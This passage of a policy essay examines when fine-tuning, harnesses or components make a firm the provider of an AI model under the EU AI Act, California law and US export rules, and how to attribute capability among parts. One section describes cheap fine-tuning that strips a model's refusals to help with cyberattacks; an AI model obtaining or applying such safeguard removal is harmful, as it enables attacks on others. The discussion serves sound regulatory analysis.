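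If the bank's base model was on the market before August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to comply, but the guidelines do not specify whether the software firm also has until then. They refer to "the provider of the modified" model without stating that the modified model is a new one. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls the Commission's answers on older models "partial".

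### How the draft of spring 2025 differed

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, initially proposed a stricter rule, with the same fixed thresholds for everyone. A modifier that used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have been presumed a provider, and one that used more than about 3 × 10^24 on a model with systemic risk would also have had the heavier duties. The software firm would have exceeded both thresholds. The final guidelines keep the higher threshold as the fallback for models with systemic risk, so a modifier of such a model that doesn't know the original training compute is treated much as the draft would have treated everyone.

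The draft was clearer than the final text. It said that the heavier duties would not be limited to the modification, and that the modifier would have to assess systemic risk anew for the whole model. It also covered modifications that push a smaller model over 10^25 FLOP. For example, if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Under the draft, the second firm would have had to assess the systemic risk if it knew the original figure, because nobody had done so before. Under the final guidelines, the modification is 31 percent of the original compute, which is too small for the firm to count as a provider under the indicative criterion. The Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

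The draft would also have treated some of a provider's own changes as creating new models, using the same fixed thresholds. The final version is simpler for large developers, which often release updated versions, and avoids arguments about when one version ends and another begins.

### Adding up successive changes

Suppose the software firm fine-tunes the model again a year later, using another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The two rounds total 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40 percent of the compute used in the original training. If the Commission adds the rounds together, the firm becomes a provider two-thirds of the way through the second round, when the total passes one-third of the original compute. If the Commission considers each round separately, neither exceeds one-third. The second round might count as about 17 percent rather than 20, because training and the first round of fine-tuning had already used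 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines do not specify which method is right, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Act refers to a "cumulative" amount of computation and the Commission holds providers responsible over a model's whole life. A running total also prevents firms from evading the rules by splitting one large modification into several small ones. The SEC's staff took the same view of small accounting errors.

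A running total of compute can overstate how much a model has changed, because some training only replaces earlier work. A firm that retrains its model each month on recent documents, using 3 percent of the original compute each time, would pass a third in the twelfth month even if the model could do nothing new. A total above a third should therefore lead the firm to check for a significant change, but should not be treated as proof that one has occurred.

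Adding up one firm's rounds of modification would still miss changes spread over several firms. If three firms in succession each add 30 percent to the training compute of the model they receive, the total more than doubles, but no firm exceeds the one-third threshold.

These questions may take time to reach a court. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026, so the first answers may be private.

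### Who answers for changes below the line

If the software firm is not a provider, Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider is responsible for the firm's fine-tuning, unless the firm markets the model under its own name. Under that reading, the original provider would have to keep its documents accurate for changes it did not make, even though the Act does not require modifiers to tell it about them.

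Orrick suggests that providers fill the gap by contract, requiring customers to report modifications and submit to audits. That could work for a company that sells access to a closed model. It is harder for open-weight models, because a licence that restricts modification too much no longer counts as free and open-source under the Act, and the provider may lose its exemption from the documentation duties. The developer of the bank's base model doesn't have this exemption, but it is unlikely to be able to audit everyone who downloads the weights.

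(A firm can also take on new duties without changing the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, gives the case of a system designed for a harmless purpose and later used in a high-risk area, which concerns the model's role and not its training.)

### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53 explicitly adds up the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, and it sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The bank's model totals 4.8 × 10^25 operations after one round of fine-tuning and 5.6 × 10^25 after two, so it is not a frontier model however the compute is counted.

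Under a total like this, a small change can push a large model over the threshold even when the change is well below the European fraction. If the base model had taken 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the software firm's fine-tuning would bring it to 1.03 × 10^26. The modification would be about 8 percent of the original, far below a third, yet the result would be over California's line. It is less clear that anyone would then have obligations under the statute, which defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, neither the original developer nor the software firm used enough.

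A developer that qualifies must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute does not define that phrase, but it requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not learn what test they use.

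The report's purpose suggests treating a version as substantially modified when the old report would mislead readers about it. A report covers things like the model's languages, forms of output, intended uses and the restrictions on them, and a large developer must add a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. A copy of a model compressed to run faster would usually need no new report. A version that had become much better at breaking into software would need one even if the training was brief, and so would a version with weaker safeguards, because the old risk assessment would no longer describe it. A new harness is a harder case because it can change what the product can do without producing a new version of the model, and the statute's phrase "substantially modified" refers to the model.

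This reading resembles the Supreme Court's test in *TSC*, under which a fact is material if it would alter the total mix of information. It has the same weakness, because the company is the first to judge its own case.

### What SB 1047 would have done

California's vetoed SB 1047 set numeric thresholds for modified models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. A model with less fine-tuning would have been a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep its own model and the derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

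The bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30 percent of its main threshold, close to the proportion the Commission later chose, but it was a fixed amount, like the thresholds in the Commission's draft. At $2 an hour for a chip, that much computing costs about $42 million, so the $10 million condition would have had no effect until computing prices fell by about three-quarters. After that, it would have exempted firms that could do the same work for less than $10 million.

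The software firm's fine-tuning cost slightly more than $10 million but used far fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, and its base model was too small for the bill to cover. The bill made the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies, a point the European guidelines only imply. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not control what strangers did with published weights. The objection has some force, but a developer can at least consider, before publishing, how easily others could make the model dangerous.

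### When developers test their own models again

AI companies had to decide what counts as a significant change before legislators did, because they had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and could not repeat every test after every update. Several measured change by "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were additional compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase in effective compute in the areas relevant to a given risk, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

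These figures are not comparable with the European one-third threshold. If fine-tuning and a harness were worth a fivefold increase in training compute, as some of the techniques reviewed by Pistillo and colleagues were, the bank's assistant would have needed new tests under Anthropic's 2024 rule but not under Google DeepMind's sixfold threshold. The Commission would still count only 20 percent. However, effective compute is an estimate that depends on the company's own judgement of its methods, and a regulator can't verify it from electricity bills.

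The limits set in months matter as much as the multiples. Companies used them because elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, keeps improving after training ends. A model that failed a test in January may pass it in June with the same weights and better tools.

OpenAI's April 2025 version relied more on description. It applied to new frontier models, to smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and to changes in how the company offered a model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied as a result. That is close to the reading of "substantially modified" suggested above, and it allows for the possibility that a model becomes more dangerous without further training. But companies can rewrite such policies whenever they like, so a law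 that relies on them needs some check on their contents.

### A compute line with a scan of consequences

Compute is a weak measure of how much a modification changes a model. If the software firm trained the base model for a third longer on similar text, scaling laws would predict a modest improvement, about the difference between training runs of 4 × 10^25 and 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet some techniques that use less compute improve a model far more.

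Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. They draw on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product can fail and ranking them by severity, frequency and ease of detection. They also recommend keeping a copy of the unmodified model, which is straightforward if the model is open-weight, so that a tester can ask both versions the same questions and see whether a fault came from the original or the modification.

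Their examples of modification range from customising prompts, to connecting a model to a firm's documents, to fine-tuning, and finally to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Distillation is another case where compute can be a misleading measure of a model's ability. Under the European guidelines, a developer need not count the compute that trained the larger model. A firm that distilled the bank's base model could therefore leave out all 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it, although much of the small model's ability would come from that training.

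Two invented cases show what a scan adds. In the first, the software firm trains the base model on another 6 trillion tokens of recent business documents, which takes 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, or 36 percent of the original training. The model's knowledge is more up to date, but tests find no new dangerous ability and no loss of safeguards. In the second, a firm fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which removes its refusals to help with attacks on computers. That takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original training. Such a small amount is realistic. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning that cost less than a dollar could undo much of the safety training of a commercial model.

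| Test | Heavy training, little change | Light training, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above one third | New provider | No new provider |
| Scan of consequences | No new provider | New provider |
| Both required | No new provider | No new provider |
| Either sufficient | New provider | New provider |

How the rule combines the compute threshold and the scan therefore matters more than the exact fraction. The dangerous case would escape a rule that required both, while a rule that required only one would burden the harmless case. It would be better to presume that a firm above the compute threshold is a provider and let it rebut the presumption with test results, as the firm in the harmless case could. A serious finding from the scan would make a firm a provider regardless of how much compute it used.

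The Commission's wording already allows for most of this, since the legal test is a significant change in capabilities or risk and the one-third compute threshold is only a sign of one. But the April 2025 draft included an assumption that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with what Qi and colleagues found. The Commission could reply that removing safeguards from an open-weight model is foreseeable, so the original provider should have allowed for it before publishing the weights. That is a fair answer if the provider did so, but not if it assessed the model with its safeguards in place. In both cases, the firm that removed the safeguards would still have no duties.

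Scanning modifications below the compute line takes work, and thousands of small firms fine-tune models. Hacker and Holweg suggest simplified compliance for smaller firms, while keeping them liable for harm. For most modifications, it might be enough for the firm to answer a few questions: whether the training data touches a dangerous subject, whether the modified model still refuses what the original refused, and whether the firm intends to publish the weights. But a firm that removes safeguards on purpose is the least likely to answer honestly, so in that case a regulator needs to test the modified model directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, similarly classifies modified models by changes in their behaviour.

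## When does one regulated component bring the whole system under the rules?

The software firm's product contains another company's model, which may carry legal duties even if the firm's fine-tuning did not create a new model. There has to be a rule for whether the product takes on the model's legal status. Export law has dealt with this question for decades, because a controlled part can leave a country inside an ordinary machine. American export law uses one rule for weapons, under which any controlled part is enough to bring the whole product under control, and another for most other goods, which depends on the part's share of the product's value. The EU AI Act instead divides the duties among the firms in the supply chain.

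### Any controlled part is enough

The US State Department controls exports of everything on the Munitions List, which covers weapons, military equipment and many of their components. Under *22 CFR Part 120*, a listed item remains controlled "following incorporation or integration into any item not described" on the list, unless the regulations make an exception. Exporters call this the see-through rule because officials look through the product to the part, though the department considers the name a "colloquial phrase", according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020). The rule covers software as well as hardware, even inside products made abroad, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *DDTC Publishes New FAQs on Defense Services Performed by U.S. Persons Abroad*.

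A controlled part keeps its own status when it is built into a product, and the product does not technically become a weapon. But the product can't be shipped without the part, so the exporter needs approval for the whole shipment, and the buyer needs approval again before sending the product to another country. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million over exports of airliners that contained a small gyroscope chip on the Munitions List, even though the chip cost a tiny fraction of the price of an aircraft.

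The rule is simple to apply, since nobody has to value the part or judge how much it contributes. An exporter also can't escape it by putting a controlled part into something bigger. It makes most sense for parts that a buyer could take out and use elsewhere. However, it gives foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. Some European satellite makers have advertised their products as "ITAR-free", referring to the American arms regulations.

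The bank's base model is not on the Munitions List. If it were, the bank would need approval to install the assistant at a foreign branch, even if staff there used it only to summarise loan applications, because the intended use after export does not by itself decide whether an item is controlled. Fine-tuning would make the rule harder to apply. Installing the gyroscope in an airliner does not change it, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the software firm could argue that its product no longer contains the listed item. The State Department could reply that it may also designate an item with "equivalent performance capabilities" to a listed one, and the dispute would then be about what the fine-tuned model can do.

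The rule would achieve little for an open-weight model, because a foreign buyer could download the model without buying the assistant. It would do more for closed weights, which a buyer might extract from a product running on the buyer's own computers.

### A share of the value

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other American exports. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as the text stood in August 2026, a product made abroad comes under American rules if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. This share, the "de minimis" level, is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a short list that includes Iran, North Korea and Cuba. For some combinations of item and destination it is zero. Any amount counts, for example, when a product containing certain American military parts is going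 to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. (Some encryption technology and chipmaking equipment also have a zero level.)

The calculation is a division:

share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made product

The manufacturer counts only the American parts that would need a licence if it shipped them to the same destination on their own. It normally values the parts at their market price in the country where it makes the product, and the product at its market price where it is sold.

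Suppose a German firm sells an industrial camera for $50,000. The camera contains an American image sensor that cost $9,000 and $6,000 worth of ordinary American parts. If the camera is going to a country for which only the sensor would need a licence, the American share is 9,000 ÷ 50,000, or 18 percent. That is below the limit for that country, so American rules don't apply. If the camera is going to North Korea, the ordinary parts count too, because even unlisted goods are controlled content for certain sanctioned countries, according to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*. The share is then 30 percent, three times the 10 percent limit for North Korea.

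The same camera can also come under the rules without any change to its design. If competition forces its price down to $35,000, the sensor's share rises to almost 26 percent. (That does not ban the sale. It means the firm must check whether it needs an American licence.)

A value rule spares products with trivial American content, and companies can usually work out the share from their invoices. But price is a poor measure of importance. A missile may need a cheap chip to find its target, and sensitive items have a zero threshold because a rule based on share of value would miss such cases.

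### Working out the share for model weights

Prices are a much worse guide for model weights, as the hypothetical case of the bank's assistant shows. American export rules generally exempt published software and technology, including weights that anyone may download and share. A licence that forbade users to share them would put this exemption in doubt.

Suppose the exemption did not exist, an American company trained the base model, and BIS controlled that model. The software firm is in Ireland and sells the assistant to several banks. For software made abroad, BIS values the product at its sales so far plus an estimate of all future sales. The firm estimates this total at $40 million.

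The value of the weights is harder to settle because the firm paid nothing for them. If no ordinary sale shows the market price, the regulations require "another reliable valuation method", such as the price of something comparable or the cost of production. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the training run cost about $56 million.

| How the firm values the weights | Value | Share of the $40 million product |
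|---|---|---|
| The price it paid | $0 | 0% |
| Training cost divided among 1,000 products built on the model | $56,000 | 0.14% |
| Licence fee for a comparable closed model, say | $6 million | 15% |
| Full training cost | $56 million | 140% |

A manufacturer can't keep using a part that costs more than the whole product sells for without going out of business. But an AI developer pays for training once and can then copy the weights for almost nothing, so the cost of the first copy is weak evidence of what any other copy is worth. The software firm could argue that a free download has a market price of zero. BIS could argue that nothing was sold, so the price is unknown and the training cost is the best evidence. Both readings are reasonable, but the first puts the assistant far below every limit and the second puts it far above.

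Closed weights have a price, but their share of the product's value still depends on the sales forecast. With a $6 million licence fee, the share is 15 percent if the firm expects $40 million in sales and 30 percent if it expects $20 million. The lower forecast would bring the same product under American rules. The firm has to document its estimates, which limits how far it can adjust them to suit itself.

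A firm can also avoid the calculation by leaving the model on its supplier's servers. American content counts as part of a product only if the product needs it to work, normally includes it when sold, and crosses the border with it. An assistant that sends each request to a remote model contains none of the model's weights, so the model's share is zero even though the assistant would be useless without it. Commerce can restrict remote access in other ways, as it did in June 2026, when it required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models.

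### The 2025 control on model weights

American export rules briefly included an entry for model weights. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added classification number 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies.

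The control exempted open weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open ones, because keeping a model from foreign buyers makes little sense if they can download a better one for free. The set of controlled models would therefore shrink whenever somebody in any country published a stronger open model. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Opus 4.6, a closed American model released about six months earlier. Under the 2025 control, a closed model a little weaker than Opus 4.6 would have been exempt, however much compute had gone into training it. The exemption would have kept the control up to date without new legislation, unlike fixed compute thresholds. But it would have required somebody to rank models by ability, so the control was only partly a compute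 rule.

The framework also covered weights trained abroad on advanced American chips, if they met the description in 4E091. BIS specified that this included fine-tuned and compressed versions. If the software firm had licensed a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it on such chips, its version would have been controlled, even if the fine-tuning had used a thousandth of the original compute. That much fine-tuning would not have made the firm a provider under the European one-third test.

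The control never took effect in practice, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the framework was due to apply, that it would not enforce the framework (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused*, 2025). But the text stayed in the regulations. The National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that the withdrawal consisted of a press release and an instruction not to enforce, so Commerce could have revived the control without notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded in May that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

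An interim rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinds the 2025 framework and removes both 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It concentrates on chips and on who may use large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so details may change.

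Since then, Commerce has had no control entry specifically for model weights, but it can still attach conditions about weights to exports of other items. In January 2026, it agreed to consider sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China case by case. One condition is that cloud companies receiving the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

### Dividing the duties in Europe

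The AI Act keeps the status of a model separate from the status of the system that contains it. The bank's base model belongs to the systemic-risk class, but the assistant does not join that class by containing it. The model's developer keeps the duties that go with the model. The software firm has the duties that go with the system, and these depend mainly on what people use the system for. They are heaviest if the system is "high-risk", a category that includes systems intended to assess whether people are creditworthy. (Whether summarising loan applications amounts to that is a question about the assistant's role in the decision.)

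In Europe, an AI system can also become high-risk because of the product it is part of. This happens when the system is a safety component and the product already needs outside safety certification under certain EU laws. If the product's manufacturer sells the two together under its own name, it takes on the duties of the AI system's provider.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that did not build a high-risk system becomes its provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank sold a high-risk version of the assistant to other banks under its own brand, the bank would become the provider. The software firm would still have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. A firm is exempt from this duty if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk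 one.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

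Suppose the assistant is high-risk and the software firm used a free software library in its harness. The library's developers have no obligations to the firm. The company that licensed the data set to the firm must agree to provide the information the firm needs about the data, at least if a fine-tuning data set counts as a component. Publishing the weights does not exempt the base model's developer, because its product is a general-purpose model. But that developer may never have heard of the software firm, so it is not clear who would negotiate the agreement. A standard document attached to the model's licence might be enough. The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary standard terms, which would help small firms that can't bargain with a large developer.

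This agreement is in addition to the documentation that the developer of the base model already owes to firms that build on it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company that developed a model is normally responsible for it, even if it supplied the model outside the EU and another firm brought it into the EU inside a system. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, however, the firm that puts the system on sale there counts as the model's provider.

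Under the one-third test, the software firm's fine-tuning is too small to make it a provider. But if the model's licence had ruled out use in the EU and the firm had sold the assistant there anyway, it would have become the provider of the whole model, including the duties for models with systemic risk, even without any fine-tuning.

Dividing the duties avoids the valuation problem and the main fault of the see-through rule, which is that one part can make a harmless product heavily regulated. But it depends on each firm passing information along, and nobody has to examine the combination unless the system is high-risk. The assistant's code-repair function doesn't fall into any of the obvious high-risk categories. If the harness made the model much better at breaking into software, the software firm might have no duty under the high-risk rules to find out, and the model's developer might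 not know that the harness exists.

### Products built on Chinese models

Whether a regulated component brings the whole product under the rules matters a good deal for Chinese models, because so many products contain them. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models form the base of roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Some of these are government-backed, including the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, which was built on Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION, which moved to a Qwen base.

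Whether a ban on a Chinese model covers systems built from it depends on the ban's wording. In February 2025 the Australian government told its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services. An official who opens the DeepSeek app on a work phone clearly breaks that order. The order is harder to apply if a software firm fine-tunes DeepSeek's open weights, renames the result and sells a ministry an assistant that runs on it. The assistant is not a DeepSeek application or web service, but it is debatable whether the fine-tuned model inside it is still a DeepSeek product.

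Bans on models "developed by" a named company would leave the same doubt. A ban on models "derived from" its weights would settle the case of the assistant but raise other questions. A firm might fine-tune a model that another firm had already fine-tuned, or distil a new model from the Chinese one without copying any of its weights. A government would have to say how closely related to the original a model must be for the ban to apply.

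The rule's wording should depend on what the government fears. If it worries that users' data will end up in China, it should ban services, because the risk depends on where the model runs. The software firm's assistant could run on the ministry's own computers and send nothing abroad, while an unmodified Chinese model on a Chinese server would send everything. If the government fears weak safeguards, slanted answers or hidden behaviour, the model's origin matters, since such traits can survive fine-tuning. In that case it should regulate derived models, preferably with testing, because fine-tuning may also have removed the fault.

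Enforcing a ban on derived models would require a record of each model's ancestry, since a buyer can't easily tell from a model's answers which weights its maker started from. The "AI bill of materials" described earlier could provide that record if suppliers filled it in honestly.

South Korea appears to have applied something close to the see-through rule. According to the National Law Review, the government reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme for relying on pre-trained components that were not independent. A strict rule is easier to justify here than in export control because the programme aimed to build a model that did not depend on others, and one borrowed component can defeat that aim even if it is cheap and harmless. The rule also applied only to companies seeking public support, so it did not restrict what anyone could sell.

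A derived model inherits its base model's legal status only where a particular rule extends that status to it. The same article's general claim that a national model built on an American or Chinese base "inherits the underlying ecosystem's legal exposure" is too broad. American export rules generally don't apply to published weights, and the rules on access to closed models don't apply to a firm that has already downloaded an open one.

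### Data sets and training recipes

Current rules seldom apply to the company that supplied the assistant's data set. American export rules cover "technology", meaning roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A collection of past loan applications probably does not fit this definition. A data set that anyone can download and share is generally outside the rules in any case.

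A training recipe, the written method a developer uses to choose data and set up training, fits the definition of technology better. The export rules don't apply if the developer publishes the recipe or if it comes from research intended for publication, but they can apply if the developer keeps it secret. Even a secret recipe adds nothing to the calculation of American content, because BIS doesn't treat technology used to design or produce foreign software as part of that software. If the software firm had trained its own model from scratch with a secret American recipe, the recipe's share of the product would be zero.

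Akin Gump explains that, under American arms-export law, weapons made abroad can come under American control if the manufacturer used technical data, software or services supplied under certain agreements approved by the State Department. The same data supplied under an ordinary export licence does not have this effect. A legislature that wanted to regulate models trained with a particular recipe could copy this arrangement, in which the supplier and the recipient accept the controls in advance. It would work for recipes that a company licenses to a known partner, but not for those that engineers remember and use at a new employer.

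In Europe, the duties concerning data fall mostly on the firms that use it. Makers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data, and providers of high-risk systems must check that their data is suitable. Data suppliers are involved mainly through the written agreement under Article 25, which covers only high-risk systems.

Data and training recipes fall outside the law, yet they can matter more than the parts it covers. A firm with a small model, a carefully chosen data set about software vulnerabilities and a good recipe might build a more dangerous system than a firm with a large general model. Even President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a lower threshold for biological data, put the duty on whoever trained the model and none on the supplier of the data. Still, there are good reasons not to regulate every data set, since most are harmless and controls on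 information get in the way of research.

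## How can a component's contribution to capability be measured?

A test based on contribution could cover the data sets and harnesses that the tests described so far mostly omit. To apply it, a regulator needs a way to work out how much of the system's capability comes from each part.

Suppose the software firm tests the bank's assistant on 100 faults in old versions of the bank's code. The base model alone repairs 20 of them, with an engineer pasting its suggestions into the files. The fine-tuned model repairs 35, the base model with the harness repairs 40, and the complete assistant repairs 70. Any combination without a base model scores 0, because there is nothing to fine-tune and nothing for the harness to run.

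### Gain, ablation and the Shapley value

The simplest measure is how much a component raises the base model's score when added on its own. Fine-tuning raises the score from 20 to 35, a gain of 15 points, and the harness raises it from 20 to 40, a gain of 20.

In an ablation, an engineer removes one component from the finished system and records how far the score drops. Without the fine-tuning, the assistant's score falls from 70 to 40, a loss of 30 points. Without the harness, it falls to 35, a loss of 35. Without the base model, the assistant loses all 70 points.

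The Shapley value averages over every order in which someone could assemble the system. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses it to credit language models that work together, writes it like this:

Shapley value of part i = sum over groups S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ score of S with i − score of S ]

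Here n is the number of parts, S is any group of parts that could be in place before part i is added, and |S| is the size of that group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before part i. Three parts have only six possible orders, so all of them can be listed.

| Order of assembly | Base model adds | Fine-tuning adds | Harness adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, fine-tuning, harness | 20 | 15 | 35 |
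| Base, harness, fine-tuning | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning, base, harness | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Harness, base, fine-tuning | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, harness, base | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness, fine-tuning, base | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 42.5 | 12.5 | 15 |

Some of these orders are impossible in practice, since a model cannot be fine-tuned before it exists. The method includes them because it treats all the parts alike. Its shares always add up to the whole score. Shapley's rule is the only one that does this while also giving equal credit to interchangeable parts, giving no credit to a part that never changes a result, and, when two tests' scores are added together, giving each part the sum of its shares on the two tests.

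Now suppose a law covers any component that accounts for at least 25 percent of the assistant's score.

| Component | Gain over the base | Loss when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 (29%) | 70 (100%) | 42.5 (61%) |
| Fine-tuning | 15 (21%) | 30 (43%) | 12.5 (18%) |
| Harness | 20 (29%) | 35 (50%) | 15 (21%) |
| Total | 55 (79%) | 135 (193%) | 70 (100%) |

For the base model, the first column gives its own score because there is nothing to measure a gain against. The fine-tuning crosses the threshold only when measured by ablation. The harness crosses it when measured by gain or by ablation, but not by Shapley value.

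The measures give different results because the parts work better together. If the gains added up, the complete assistant would repair 20 + 15 + 20 = 55 faults. It repairs 70, and the extra 15 appear only when fine-tuning and harness are both present, perhaps because the fine-tuned model writes better repairs and the harness lets it test them. Ablation counts all 15 toward the fine-tuning and again toward the harness, while the gain counts them toward neither. The Shapley value splits them equally among the three parts. It also gives the base model half of the fine-tuning's 15-fault gain, since fine-tuning has no effect without a model.

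The right figure depends on its use. A regulator that wants to know whether taking the harness off the market would make an assistant safe needs the ablation figure. A court dividing damages among suppliers would do better with Shapley values, which total 100 percent, because with shares totalling 193 percent the suppliers would pay almost twice the damages. The gain is useful to a data supplier that has to work out its position before it knows what else the software firm will add.

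Shapley values also depend on how someone divides the system into parts. If the base model counts as given and only the fine-tuning and the harness share the credit for the 50 points they add, the fine-tuning gets 22.5 points (32 percent of the full score) and the harness gets 27.5 (39 percent), so both now cross the 25 percent line. If the harness maker instead sells its product as two packages that do not work without each other, each package gets about 10.4 points, or 15 percent. Together they get more credit than the undivided harness did, but neither reaches 25 percent. Ablation still detects the contribution of each package, since removing either one lowers the score by the full 35 points. But ablation can miss the contribution of redundant parts. If the firm installs two tools that do the same job, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both appear to contribute nothing.

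### One model, two harnesses

A recent example of components that can substitute for each other comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, compared two harnesses around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the history when it grows too long.

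Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. The two scores come from different settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the harness's contribution. When both use the same setting, the gap is sometimes smaller and sometimes much larger.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
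|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Take low effort and the Standard harness as the starting point and treat more effort and the better harness as two components. Each does a great deal alone: raising the effort to maximum adds 45.2 points, and switching harness adds 80.5. Together they add only 81.1, because once the harness is good the effort hardly matters. Ablation would therefore credit the extra effort with 0.6 points, less than 1 percent of the improvement. By gain it accounts for 56 percent, and by Shapley value for 28. In the bank's assistant the ablation losses added up to too much, and here they add up to too little. (With the Standard harness the low setting also did worse than no reasoning at all, which scored 35.2 percent, so no single cell deserves too much weight.)

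These all compare one harness with another. A bare model can't play the games, since something has to show it the board and pass on its moves, so nobody can measure the gain from having a harness rather than none.

The adapter outscored the Standard harness at maximum effort even though its run cost less, $17,332 against $26,098. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely reason. In July the company found that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. With those two settings changed, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra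 support the general point.

The press compared Astra's score of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made this comparison itself, and explains that the higher score was obtained with an adapter and the lower one with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 percent. Readers credited the model with some of the gain that came from the harness, and a regulator that ranked models by published scores would make the same mistake.

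### Does the model or the harness matter more?

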